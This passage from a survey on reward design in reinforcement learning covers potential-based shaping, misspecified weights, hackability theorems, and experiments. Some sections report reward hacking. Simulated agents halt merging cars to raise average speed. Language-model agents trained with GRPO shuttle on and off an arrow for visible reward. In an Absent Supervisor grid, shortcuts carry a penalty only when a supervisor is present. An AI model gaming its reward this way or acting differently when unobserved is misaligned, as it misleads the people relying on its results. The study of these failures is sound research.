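In a task that ends after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains, and the agent's actions can affect which state comes last. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with potential 0, the agent gets $1{,}000\gamma$ for the first ending and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second. The worse ending therefore gives the agent more reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes any discount factor a designer is likely to use.

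Grześ solves this by setting the potential of the last state to zero. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move, but this doesn't work, because the states just before the two endings can have the same difference in potential. The zero-potential rule applies however an episode ends, including by a time limit. A state where one episode runs out of time can keep its usual potential in other episodes that pass through it.

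Under this rule, the reward for crossing the finish line can be negative. Suppose a boat's potential rises from 0 at the start to 90 just before the line, the finishing reward is 50, and there is no discounting. Crossing the line gives 50 − 90 = −40 points, but the boat has already received 90 points on the way, so its total is the intended 50. A designer who sees the −40 in the training logs might mistake it for a penalty for winning and be tempted to remove it. If the designer applies the rule at the finish but forgets that sinking also ends the episode, a boat that sinks just short of the line keeps its 90 points and scores higher than a boat that finishes with 50.

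One-time pickups work the same way. The designer can turn them into a potential by scoring each state by the number collected so far. The boat then loses those points when it crosses the finish line. The pickups can still guide early learning, but a detour to collect one no longer increases the return.

The factor $\gamma$ is also easy to forget, and omitting it can change which behavior is best. Suppose the boat is next to the finish in a state with potential 9, the finishing reward is 5, and $\gamma = 0.99$. With the correct formula, each step of waiting gives a reward of 0.99 × 9 − 9 = −0.09, and waiting forever gives a discounted total of −9. Finishing gives 5 − 9 = −4, so it is better by 5 points, the same as without shaping. If the programmer uses the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead, waiting gives 0 and finishing still gives −4, so the boat does best by stopping just short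 of the line.

Time limits that exist only for convenience in training need different treatment. Pardo and colleagues recommend that the algorithm add an estimate of the rewards after the cut-off. If it learns that estimate from shaped rewards, the estimate already includes a term of $-\Phi(s_N)$, which cancels the leftover term. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract the leftover term twice.

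### What the guarantee leaves out

In principle, a potential can make learning much faster, but it isn't guaranteed to. If $\Phi(s)$ equals the best return from $s$, then the best return under the shaped reward is zero from every state, and the agent can recognise a good move without looking further ahead. Designers don't know this function before training, so they estimate it. For a grid where moves succeed with a probability of 0.8, Ng, Harada and Russell used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. When the agent also had to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, they based the potential on the number of flags collected, with each new flag raising it by a fifth of the estimated length of the trip. A poor estimate can lead the agent to explore the wrong places, and potential-based shaping has slowed learning in some experiments.

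The cancellation holds for every policy, as both Klassen and *Reward Shaping* point out, so a policy that falls 5 points short of the best return under the shaped reward also falls 5 points short under the original one. But an engineer can't use this guarantee to predict which policy a half-trained agent will have when training stops, because two potentials that are equally safe in theory can produce quite different policies after the same number of steps.

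Knox adds that people often overlook the method's assumptions. One is that the agent stores a separate estimate for each state, whereas a neural network shares its parameters between states. Another is that the task is "proper", which Klassen defines for undiscounted tasks as meaning that every policy eventually reaches the end. This assumption fails if a boat can wait or circle forever.

The course notes mention a 2003 result by Wiewiora that, for agents that do store separate estimates, adding the potential to the starting estimates brings the same advantages as shaping. Potential-based shaping therefore arguably follows Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge of how to do the task into the starting estimates, even though it appears to ignore that advice.

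The proof's most important limit is that shaping preserves the original reward's optimal policy even if that policy is bad. If circling in the lagoon is best under the game's score, it's still best after adding any potential for progress round the track. To change that, the designer would have to remove the target points, or convert them into a potential, and then add a reward for finishing. A potential also can't supply the new measurements needed for the robot that flipped its red block. Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller specification would also require the block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

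### A race that no weights select

The same problem can arise when every measurement is sensible. Suppose a designer counts pickups and finishes, and the boat has three strategies:

- Looping in the lagoon earns 100 pickups and 0 finishes per hour.
- Reckless racing earns 0 pickups and 10 finishes per hour, with many collisions.
- A clean race, which is what the designer wants, earns 40 pickups and 4 finishes per hour.

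Only the ratio of the weights matters, so let a pickup be worth 1 point. The hourly scores are then:

| Points per finish | Looping | Reckless racing | Clean race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 12 | 100 | 120 | 88 |
| 20 | 100 | 200 | 120 |

No value of $w_F$ gives the clean race the highest reward. It beats looping only if $40 + 4w_F > 100$, so a finish must be worth more than 15 points. It beats reckless racing only if $40 + 4w_F > 10w_F$, so a finish must be worth less than about 6.7 points. A designer who tries one value after another will see the boat switch from looping to reckless racing at 10 points, and might conclude that the right value is near 10.

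A boat that loops for 24 minutes of each hour and races recklessly for the other 36 collects 40 pickups and finishes 6 times. It matches the clean race on pickups and beats it on finishes, so this mixture scores higher than the clean race under any positive weights. Either looping or reckless racing alone must score at least as high as the mixture, so at least one of them also outscores the clean race.

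Small changes to the numbers can make reweighting work. If the clean race had 7 finishes per hour instead of 4, it would earn the most reward for any finishing reward between about 8.6 and 13.3 points. Reweighting can pick out a strategy that offers a good combination of the things the reward counts. It fails in the original example because the clean race gives up pickups and finishes in exchange for safety, which the reward doesn't count.

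A more elaborate formula based on pickups and finishes wouldn't help either. The designer could give the highest reward for exactly 40 pickups and 4 finishes, but a reckless boat could slow down until it matched those numbers and earn just as much. To distinguish reckless racing from clean racing, the designer has to measure something that differs between them. Suppose looping causes 30 collisions per hour, reckless racing 50 and the clean race 2. With 1 point per pickup, 10 per finish and −2 per collision, the clean race scores highest with 76 points, compared with 40 for looping and 0 for reckless racing.

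### Omitted features under heavy optimisation

Clean driving takes time that the boat could spend earning points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this kind of trade-off in a general model. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be increased without limit. A robot gradually changes the world to increase an objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

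Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes. This holds for any continuous objective that rises with each attribute it includes, which covers weighted sums with any positive weights as well as formulas that are not weighted sums.

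Their main example is a system that recommends content. The designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

For example, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the attributes it is rewarded for, it may pass through a state with 5 units of each attribute, where the total is 20. If it continues, it ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. Giving revenue twice the weight of engagement quality lowers the final total to 13.4, and diversity and well-being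 still end at zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that losing an omitted attribute isn't always a disaster, and their second theorem identifies when it is. Roughly, the condition is that no attribute can go to an extreme while the person's overall utility stays above a fixed level. Under that condition, optimising any incomplete objective can push the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition fails if, for example, the person values all attributes equally and the robot can always trade them one for one, because total utility then stays the same however unequal the attributes become.

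The model also assumes that having more of one attribute never makes it easier to have more of another. This is a strong assumption for a boat race. If collisions often sank the boat, a reward for finishing would discourage some collisions even if it included no term for safety. An omitted feature is most at risk when the agent can sacrifice it without losing any reward.

In the example with four attributes, the best outcome comes partway through, which suggests stopping early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation to protect against misspecified objectives. It is hard to know when to stop, because the objective is still rising and leaves out the attributes that have started to suffer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the person change the objective at regular intervals, based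 on the current allocation of resources. They show that, in theory, this can leave the person better off even under adversarial assumptions about the robot. A series of incomplete objectives can therefore work when a fixed one fails, but only if the person can see which attributes are being neglected.

### How close the weights must be

Suppose the reward includes everything that matters and only the weights are wrong. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether an agent could improve its score under the designer's reward while doing worse under the true one. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders.

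Their introductory example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the true values of the rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, a designer can safely give each room a weight of 1, because cleaning two rooms is always better than cleaning one under both the true values and the designer's weights. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the same weights are hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen (2 against 1) but has a lower true value (2.5 against 3).

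Leaving a room out can also be harmless. When all three rooms are worth 1, a reward for only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never reverses a true ranking, though it creates some ties. A reward for only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the omitted details should matter less in total than any single detail the reward includes.

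These safe examples depend on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions. Considering only policies that score well under the designer's reward doesn't avoid the result.

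This is because return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Suppose only pickups and finishes matter in the boat race, and a finish is truly worth 14 pickups but the designer sets it at 12. An agent that gives up one finish for 13 more pickups gains 1 point under the designer's weights and loses 1 point of true value. If the boat can mix its strategies in any proportions, it can make this trade in any amount, however small. So the designer's weights are hackable, even though reckless racing is the best of the three strategies under both sets of weights.

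That example also shows how demanding the definition is. Two reward functions can be hackable even if they have the same optimal policy, and the definition does not depend on how much true value the agent loses. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition should include a threshold, so that reward hacking occurs only when the true reward falls below it. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is conservative and leave open whether some hackable rewards are safe in a probabilistic or approximate sense, or when optimisation is limited. For someone choosing weights, the theorem rules out a guarantee that every increase in the score is a real improvement, but an approximate weight can still produce the right behaviour.

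For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that some useful unhackable reward that isn't equivalent to the true one always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted) must not all lie on a single line. If they do, any reward function that distinguishes between the policies ranks them in one order or its exact reverse, so no ranking can be different but still compatible. The paper also extends the theory to agents that exploit errors in a learned model of their environment, where it finds a similar impossibility result but no guarantee of a safe alternative for finite lists.

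### Orderings that no Markov reward expresses

Adding the missing measurements is usually possible in principle. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Leike and colleagues that any desired behaviour is optimal under some reward function. That result allows rewards that depend on the agent's history, and Skalse and colleagues give a similar construction for ordinary rewards. However, the result concerns a single behaviour, and designers often care about how several behaviours compare.

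Abel and colleagues studied this wider problem in 2021 and found, according to Skalse and colleagues, that Markov reward functions can't specify every ordering of policies or trajectories. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's current state, its action and perhaps the next state, so it can't reflect anything earlier that the state doesn't record.

A course with two buoys shows why. The boat passes each buoy on the left or the right, and the designer wants it to pass both on the same side but doesn't care which. The reward has four adjustable numbers, one for each side of each buoy. The two acceptable routes, left–left and right–right, together use each number once, and so do the two unacceptable routes, left–right and right–left. Both pairs therefore have the same combined return, so the acceptable routes can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change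 this, because it shrinks both numbers at the second buoy by the same factor.

If the designer only wanted left–left, rewarding the left side at both buoys would be enough. To accept either matching pair and reject mismatched ones, the designer has to add the side the boat took at the first buoy to the state. The reward at the second buoy can then depend on whether the sides match.

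## Experiments: what simulated agents do when the weights change

In theory, points that an agent can collect only once are much safer than points it can keep collecting. A small version of Pac-Man allows a direct comparison. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, trained agents to eat every pellet before a ghost caught them. An agent always earned 10 points for winning and lost 10 if the ghost caught it. Only the points for eating a pellet and for surviving a step varied. The table gives the share of 1,000 test games that the agents won after different amounts of training:

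| Points per pellet | Points per step survived | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

By the end of training, agents that earned 1 point per pellet and agents that earned 10 performed about the same, and agents that earned nothing for pellets did almost as well. The pellet rewards mainly made learning faster. Pac-Man is a favourable case for these rewards because the player wins by eating all the pellets.

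Adding one point for each step survived ruined the result. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost, which eventually caught it. Surviving ten steps earned as much as winning, and winning ended the survival points. In the earlier loop inequality, survival is a one-step loop. The win rate was still rising after 2,500 episodes, so more training might have helped a little. Zhai and colleagues' table doesn't include a much smaller survival reward, such as 0.01 points, which might have done little harm. They advise keeping repeatable rewards small compared with the final one.

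### The nearest subgoal or the shortest route

Zhai and colleagues also worked out why one-time rewards speed up learning. They analyse value iteration, an algorithm that starts by valuing every state at zero and then updates all the values in repeated sweeps. Each sweep spreads the effect of a reward one step further. If only the goal gives a reward, an agent $d$ steps away needs $d$ sweeps before it can tell which way to go. If every route passes through the same subgoals in the same order, and each gives a reward once, the agent needs only as many sweeps as there are steps in the longest gap. In one of their small grids, this cuts the number of sweeps from 8 to 3. The agent still takes the shortest route, whatever the sizes of the rewards, as long as they are positive.

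With several possible routes, the sizes start to matter. Let each subgoal be worth $p$, the goal $F$, and the minimum distance between subgoals $h$. Zhai and colleagues prove that an agent that can't reach the goal without passing another subgoal will head for the nearest one if

$$\gamma + \gamma^h \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{F}{p} < \frac{1}{1-\gamma^h}.$$

With a much larger $F$, the agent might prefer a more distant subgoal that leads to the goal sooner. Zhai and colleagues' theorem also gives a range of ratios for $\gamma + \gamma^h > 1$, but that range is empty because its lower limit is above its upper limit. The guarantee therefore requires subgoals at least 22 steps apart at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which rules out many practical tasks. They point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and their agents reached the goal in mazes with much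 closer subgoals.

A second theorem covers states from which the agent can go straight to the goal. It will do so if the goal isn't too much further away than the nearest subgoal, and a larger $F$ increases how much further away the goal can be. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $p = 2$ and subgoals 22 steps apart, the goal can be up to 11 steps further away when $F = 10$, and up to 20 when $F = 1{,}000$. Raising the final reward from a modest value to a large one therefore shifts the agent's preference from going subgoal to subgoal to taking the shortest route.

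The experiments used grid mazes with locked doors, where the agent earned 2 points for each key it picked up and each door it opened, counted once per episode. In a maze labeled as having three doors, with 10 points for reaching the goal, 90 of 100 agents reached the goal after 40 training episodes, compared with 3 of 100 without the intermediate rewards.

In a second maze, called 4-Door, they compared goals worth 10 and 1,000 points:

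| Training episodes | Average steps, goal worth 10 | Average steps, goal worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

The shortest route takes 12 steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, arriving after 12 steps instead of 24 makes a 10-point goal worth about 2.3 points more, and the agent can make up that difference by opening extra doors on the longer route. For a 1,000-point goal, the difference is about 225 points, more than the agent could make up by opening doors in this maze.

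Both versions eventually reached the goal in all 100 trials, so the larger final reward is needed only if the objective is to get there quickly. Its advantage took more than 750 episodes to become large, and a designer who stopped at 150 might have concluded that the size of the final reward made little difference.

### Equal and rising rewards on a chain

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy and still differ in how fast an agent learns it. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, 2022) generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava square. Only about 5,000 made the intended policy optimal, and learning speed varied widely even among those.

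They then used a chain of 60 states, with the agent starting at the left end and the goal at the right, and a discount factor of 0.95. Their goal-only design gave a reward of +1 at the goal and −1 in every other state as a step cost. A second design made every third state before the goal a subgoal, 19 in all, and gave each one −0.7 instead of −1. The agent learned more slowly with these equal subgoal rewards than with the goal-only design.

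A rough calculation suggests why. These subgoals give their reward on every visit, so an agent at the first one can step away and come straight back, earning the better reward on every second step. If it heads for the goal, it reaches a subgoal only on every third step, and the goal is 57 steps away, so discounting leaves about 5 percent of its value. Heading for the goal has a return of about −17.03, and going back and forth has a return of about −17.08. Heading for the goal is better by only about 0.05, which is hard to learn from noisy estimates. With −0.68 per subgoal instead of −0.7, going back and forth would have been better.

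Sowerby and colleagues also let an optimisation program choose a separate reward for each subgoal. It chose rewards that rose towards the goal, and the agent learned significantly faster than it did with equal rewards. The rise partly offsets the discounting and gives the agent a reason to move on to the next subgoal. The experiment doesn't show that equal rewards are always worse, because the only equal value they report, −0.7, was very close to failing, and a lower value would have left a wider margin.

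### When many different weights work

Choosing weights isn't always this delicate. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Each policy could take between 12 and 72 hours to train, so trial and error is expensive. The reward had up to three parts:

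$$w_{\text{bonus}} \times \text{success} - w_{\text{distance}} \times \text{distance to target} - w_{\text{effort}} \times \text{effort}.$$

In one task, the agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. Without the effort term, every tested bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave a success rate of 100 percent, but training took longer at larger weights, increasing from 12 million steps at a weight of 8 to 24 million at 100. Changing the distance weight between 0.1 and 10 also made little difference.

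Some weights still made the agent fail. With a bonus weight of 0.25, it moved its finger to the right button but usually didn't press it, possibly because a correct press brings up a new target, often further away, and a small bonus may not make up for the extra distance penalty. Without a bonus or a distance term, success rates were below 25 percent. There was also less room for error in the effort weight. Above 10, three of the four effort formulas prevented the agent from doing the task, since the easiest way to save effort is to keep still.

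The structure of the reward probably explains much of the tolerance. The distance term can only subtract points, so the agent can't earn any by hovering near a button, and it gets the bonus only once for each correct press.

In another task, the agent had to keep its fingertip inside a moving sphere and earned the bonus at every time step it succeeded. Bonus weights between 0.125 and 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 made the agent less accurate. Selder and colleagues suspect this is because the bonus adds up over the episode. If the agent acts 20 times per second, the rate at which they measured its success, it can collect the bonus 200 times in a ten-second episode. With a weight of 8, those bonuses total up to 1,600 points, compared with 80 for ten correct button presses.

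This differs from circling in the lagoon, because here the designer wants the agent to collect the bonus. A very large bonus may instead outweigh the distance term, which guides the agent back after it loses the sphere. Selder and colleagues recommend a low weight for a bonus that the agent can earn repeatedly. If the bonus ends the trial, they recommend raising it when the agent reaches the target but doesn't finish the task, and lowering it when training takes too long.

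They checked this advice on two more tasks. For typing on a keyboard, where pressing a correct key ended the episode, they chose a bonus of 30. The agent's error rate fell to 10 percent or less within 2 million training steps, whereas earlier work had used a two-stage training scheme and 5 million steps. For parking a toy car by remote control, where the agent could earn the bonus at many time steps, they chose a weight of 1, and the agent always succeeded. With an added bonus for touching the joystick, the agent still always succeeded, and the car moved slightly faster.

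### Wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong scope

Selder and colleagues' reward contained the things they wanted, so finding good weights was enough. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately built rewards with faults of three kinds:

- **Wrong weights.** The reward includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, such as too small a penalty for acceleration in traffic.
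- **Wrong measure.** The reward tries to capture the right concept with the wrong quantity. For example, it uses average speed to represent how well traffic is flowing, when the designer cares about commute times.
- **Wrong scope.** The reward measures too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

They used four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars on a road where the others behaved like human drivers. In the COVID-19 simulation, it set the strictness of social distancing in a population based on Austin, Texas. It also flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine faulty rewards and scored the resulting behaviour with what they had defined as the true reward:

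| Simulation | Fault | Kind | Did true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed near the merge only | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health penalty too small | Weights | No | No |
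| COVID-19 | No political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement worth too little | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

The abrupt failures appeared as agents became more capable. Pan and colleagues made the neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, depending on the simulation. When they rewarded average speed on a highway with a merging lane, the smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the merging cars altogether. This raised the average speed because the rest of the traffic moved faster, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

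Changing a weight can't fix this. If 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one is stopped, waiting to merge, the average speed of all 21 is about 28.6. If the waiting car merges and everyone slows to 27, the average falls to 27. Increasing the weight on speed makes keeping the car stopped even more attractive. The designer needs to measure commute times instead.

Reweighting can by definition repair wrong weights, but wrong weights caused only one of the five failures in the table. The other four came from a wrong measure or scope. Fixing a wrong scope requires measurements from the places the reward left out. Reweighting can fix the missing political cost only if the designer already calculates that cost. The designer can then treat its absence as a weight of zero and raise that weight, as with the missing finishing bonus in CoastRunners. Otherwise, the designer has to add a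 new measurement.

The table may also make wrong weights look safer than they are. With the faulty Riverraid weights, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a separate test of ways to detect bad policies, one of the researchers labelled policies trained with the two faulty sets of traffic weights, marking 7 of 10 as "problematic" for one set and 9 of 12 for the other. The main table lists one of these sets as harmless. The labels compared policies with one another and left out ambiguous cases, so they aren't failure rates, but they suggest that whether a set of weights counts as harmful depends on how bad a policy must be to count as a failure.

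The choice of true reward can also be debatable. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they imagine a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient with good insurance might call it a success.

Because the changes are abrupt, weights that work on a small agent may fail on a larger one. A positive correlation between the faulty reward and the true one doesn't rule out failure either, since the two were positively correlated in most of the cases that failed. Pan and colleagues tried to detect failures by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested performed poorly on at least one task. Their networks were tiny by current standards, and they chose the faults themselves, so five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how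 often real rewards fail.

### Letting an outer optimiser choose the blend

A designer who trusts one part of the reward can use it to tune the rest automatically. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presents a method with two nested loops. The inner loop trains an agent on a blend of a primary reward, which measures whether the agent has done the task, and an auxiliary reward, which contains the designer's hints. The outer loop scores the trained agent using only the primary reward and adjusts the blend to improve that score. It also favours blends that work with a low discount factor, because those give the agent more immediate guidance.

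They compared this method, BARFI, with simply adding the two rewards. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MountainCar it has to get a car up a hill. Some hints rewarded the actions of a good policy, and others were misleading or only partly useful:

| Method | CartPole, good hints | CartPole, misleading hints | MountainCar, good hints | MountainCar, partly useful hints |
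|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Potential-style shaping | 9.0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

BARFI lost a little performance when the hints were good but avoided a collapse when they were bad. The guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell covers potentials that depend only on the state. Here the hints depended on the agent's action, so the strange results for potential-style shaping don't contradict it. If each correct action scores 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that acts correctly twice in a row receives a shaping reward of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 for the first action. If it acts wrongly and then correctly, it receives 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 for the wrong action.

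Another experiment recreates the lagoon in a small grid. The agent earned 100 points at the goal and 50 each time it entered the centre square, so two visits to the centre were worth as much as finishing. This kind of bonus can lead an agent to cycle around the centre, but BARFI learned to penalise entering it, which avoided the problem. It did this by learning a separate weight for each state, and its formula can also add a new reward term. This gives it far more freedom than a designer who changes one weight for the whole environment.

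They also tested HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for the force applied to its joints. With the first penalty weight, all the methods they compared appeared to learn. When they made the penalty four times larger, only the two versions of their own method made progress. Something similar happened with the simulated arm when its effort weight was too large.

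BARFI depends on a correct primary reward. If the designer of the boat race supplied the CoastRunners score as the primary reward, the outer loop would search for a blend that made the boat score more points by circling. A correct but very sparse reward can also be a problem, because the outer loop has no basis for comparing blends until some agent reaches the goal.

### Language models on the small boat track

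*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026) runs the small boat race with agents built on language models. Each model received the grid as text, its role and the available moves, but no description of the goal or the reward. In 50-step episodes, one of the four models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove laps and averaged 48.4 on the hidden score, which measures progress round the track. Another, GPT-5-mini, averaged 12.7. In the episode the paper illustrates, GPT-5-mini began stepping on and off one arrow after step 36.

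This first result may not be reward hacking, since a model that doesn't know the goal might just be confused. The paper tests this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its average hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without that instruction.

The training experiments, which used four models from the older Qwen2.5 family with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, give clearer evidence. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. Before training, all four models scored poorly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 points of visible reward, but their hidden scores ended near zero. They had learned to move repeatedly on and off an arrow. Because of its cost,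 the 14-billion-parameter run was stopped before it fully converged.

The paper attributes this to a failure of exploration, saying that the models find the shuttle immediately and never try a lap. That may be true, but it can't be the whole explanation. Laps and shuttling earn the same reward under the track's usual rules, so without a lap bonus, an agent that discovered the lap would have no reason to switch.

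The repairs the paper discusses don't change the reward weights. They include assigning credit to individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its past moves, and rewarding more varied output. None solved the problem in the environments where the researchers tried them. Much of this testing used Absent Supervisor, a grid where taking a shortcut always lowers the hidden score but carries a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present. Raising the penalty's weight wouldn't help when the supervisor is absent, because the visible penalty is then zero.

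In another grid, Island Navigation, exploration does seem to be the main problem. Reaching the goal earns the most points, but the smaller models learned to walk into the water. The agent lost 1 point per step and entering the water ended the episode, so drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, but other runs did not do so reliably. A smaller step penalty would reduce the advantage of drowning over wandering, but the model would still have to find the goal.

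### What small simulations can show

In a simulation, researchers can change one number, keep everything else the same, and check the result against an objective they already know, so the collapse in the last row of the Pac-Man table is convincing evidence about the survival reward. This one failure disproves the claim that small intermediate rewards are always harmless.

Successes are harder to interpret, because the agent may not have found an exploit yet. In the 4-Door maze, most of the effect of a larger final reward appeared only after more than a thousand episodes, and some of the failures Pan and colleagues found appeared only in larger networks. Weights that work with one training algorithm can also fail with another. A small grid has few possible exploits, so success there is weak evidence that the weights would work in a large game or on a real road.

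None of these experiments was designed to choose weights in one environment and test them in a longer one. Zhai and colleagues came closest by using 2 points per subgoal and 10 for the goal in both of their door mazes, and agents learned to reach the goal in both. Selder and colleagues applied the same guidelines to typing and parking but chose a bonus of 30 for one task and 1 for the other.

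## Studies of designers: how people set the weights and where they go wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to write a reward function for a small grid. The researchers then tested whether each reward function still worked when the two places that mattered were further apart.

They also surveyed 24 practitioners about the reward function they had designed most recently, and 92 percent had used trial and error to design it. Seven of the 24 had changed their reward because the agent was exploiting a loophole, and 13 had changed it because the agent stopped improving before it performed well enough. The people in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four reward functions each. Trying that many would have taken two to twelve days with the simulated arm that Selder and colleagues trained.

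### A grid with food and water

The task, Hungry Thirsty, comes from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and an episode lasts 200 steps. At each step, the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and eating relieves its hunger for just one step. After drinking, it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, and it must then go back to the water to drink.

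The final objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Drinking is a necessary step towards this but doesn't count for anything itself. The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the true measure of success alongside the numbers chosen by two participants, P23 and P25:

| Agent's condition | True measure | P23 | P25 |
|---|---|---|---|
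| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A designer can choose the true measure as the reward function, so changing the four numbers is always enough to correct a mistake. If experts still get them wrong, a missing measurement can't be the cause.

### How distance makes a reward invalid

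Booth and colleagues tested a reward function by using value iteration to compute an approximately optimal policy for it, then comparing that policy's performance with that of the best policy under the true measure. They called the reward valid for a given placement of food and water if the two policies performed equally well. Since value iteration had full knowledge of the grid, a failure came from the reward (or the participant's discount factor) and not from too little training.

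Most participants (83 percent) wrote a reward that was valid when food and water were at adjacent corners, but only 47 percent wrote one that was valid when they were at opposite corners. The first 12 participants worked with a 6 × 6 grid, and four of them wrote rewards that were valid at opposite corners. After seeing people struggle, the researchers switched to a 4 × 4 grid, and 10 of the 18 participants who used it wrote such rewards. This is consistent with longer distances making the weights harder to set, but the groups are small and contain different people.

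P23's reward is valid at adjacent corners and invalid at opposite ones. In the 4 × 4 grid, the food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest placement and 9 in the hardest, because walls block some routes. Suppose the agent has just drunk and sets off for the food. If it arrives before it gets thirsty, it can eat for ten steps on average. The last of those leaves it fed but thirsty, so eating earns 9 × 1 + 0.5 = 9.5 points. It then walks back and drinks:

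| Part of the trip | 3 steps apart | 9 steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, 0.5 per step | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Eating for ten steps | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Walking back thirsty, −0.05 per step | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Drinking once | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total for the trip | 11.35 | 14.05 |
| Staying at the water for equally long | 8.5 | 14.5 |

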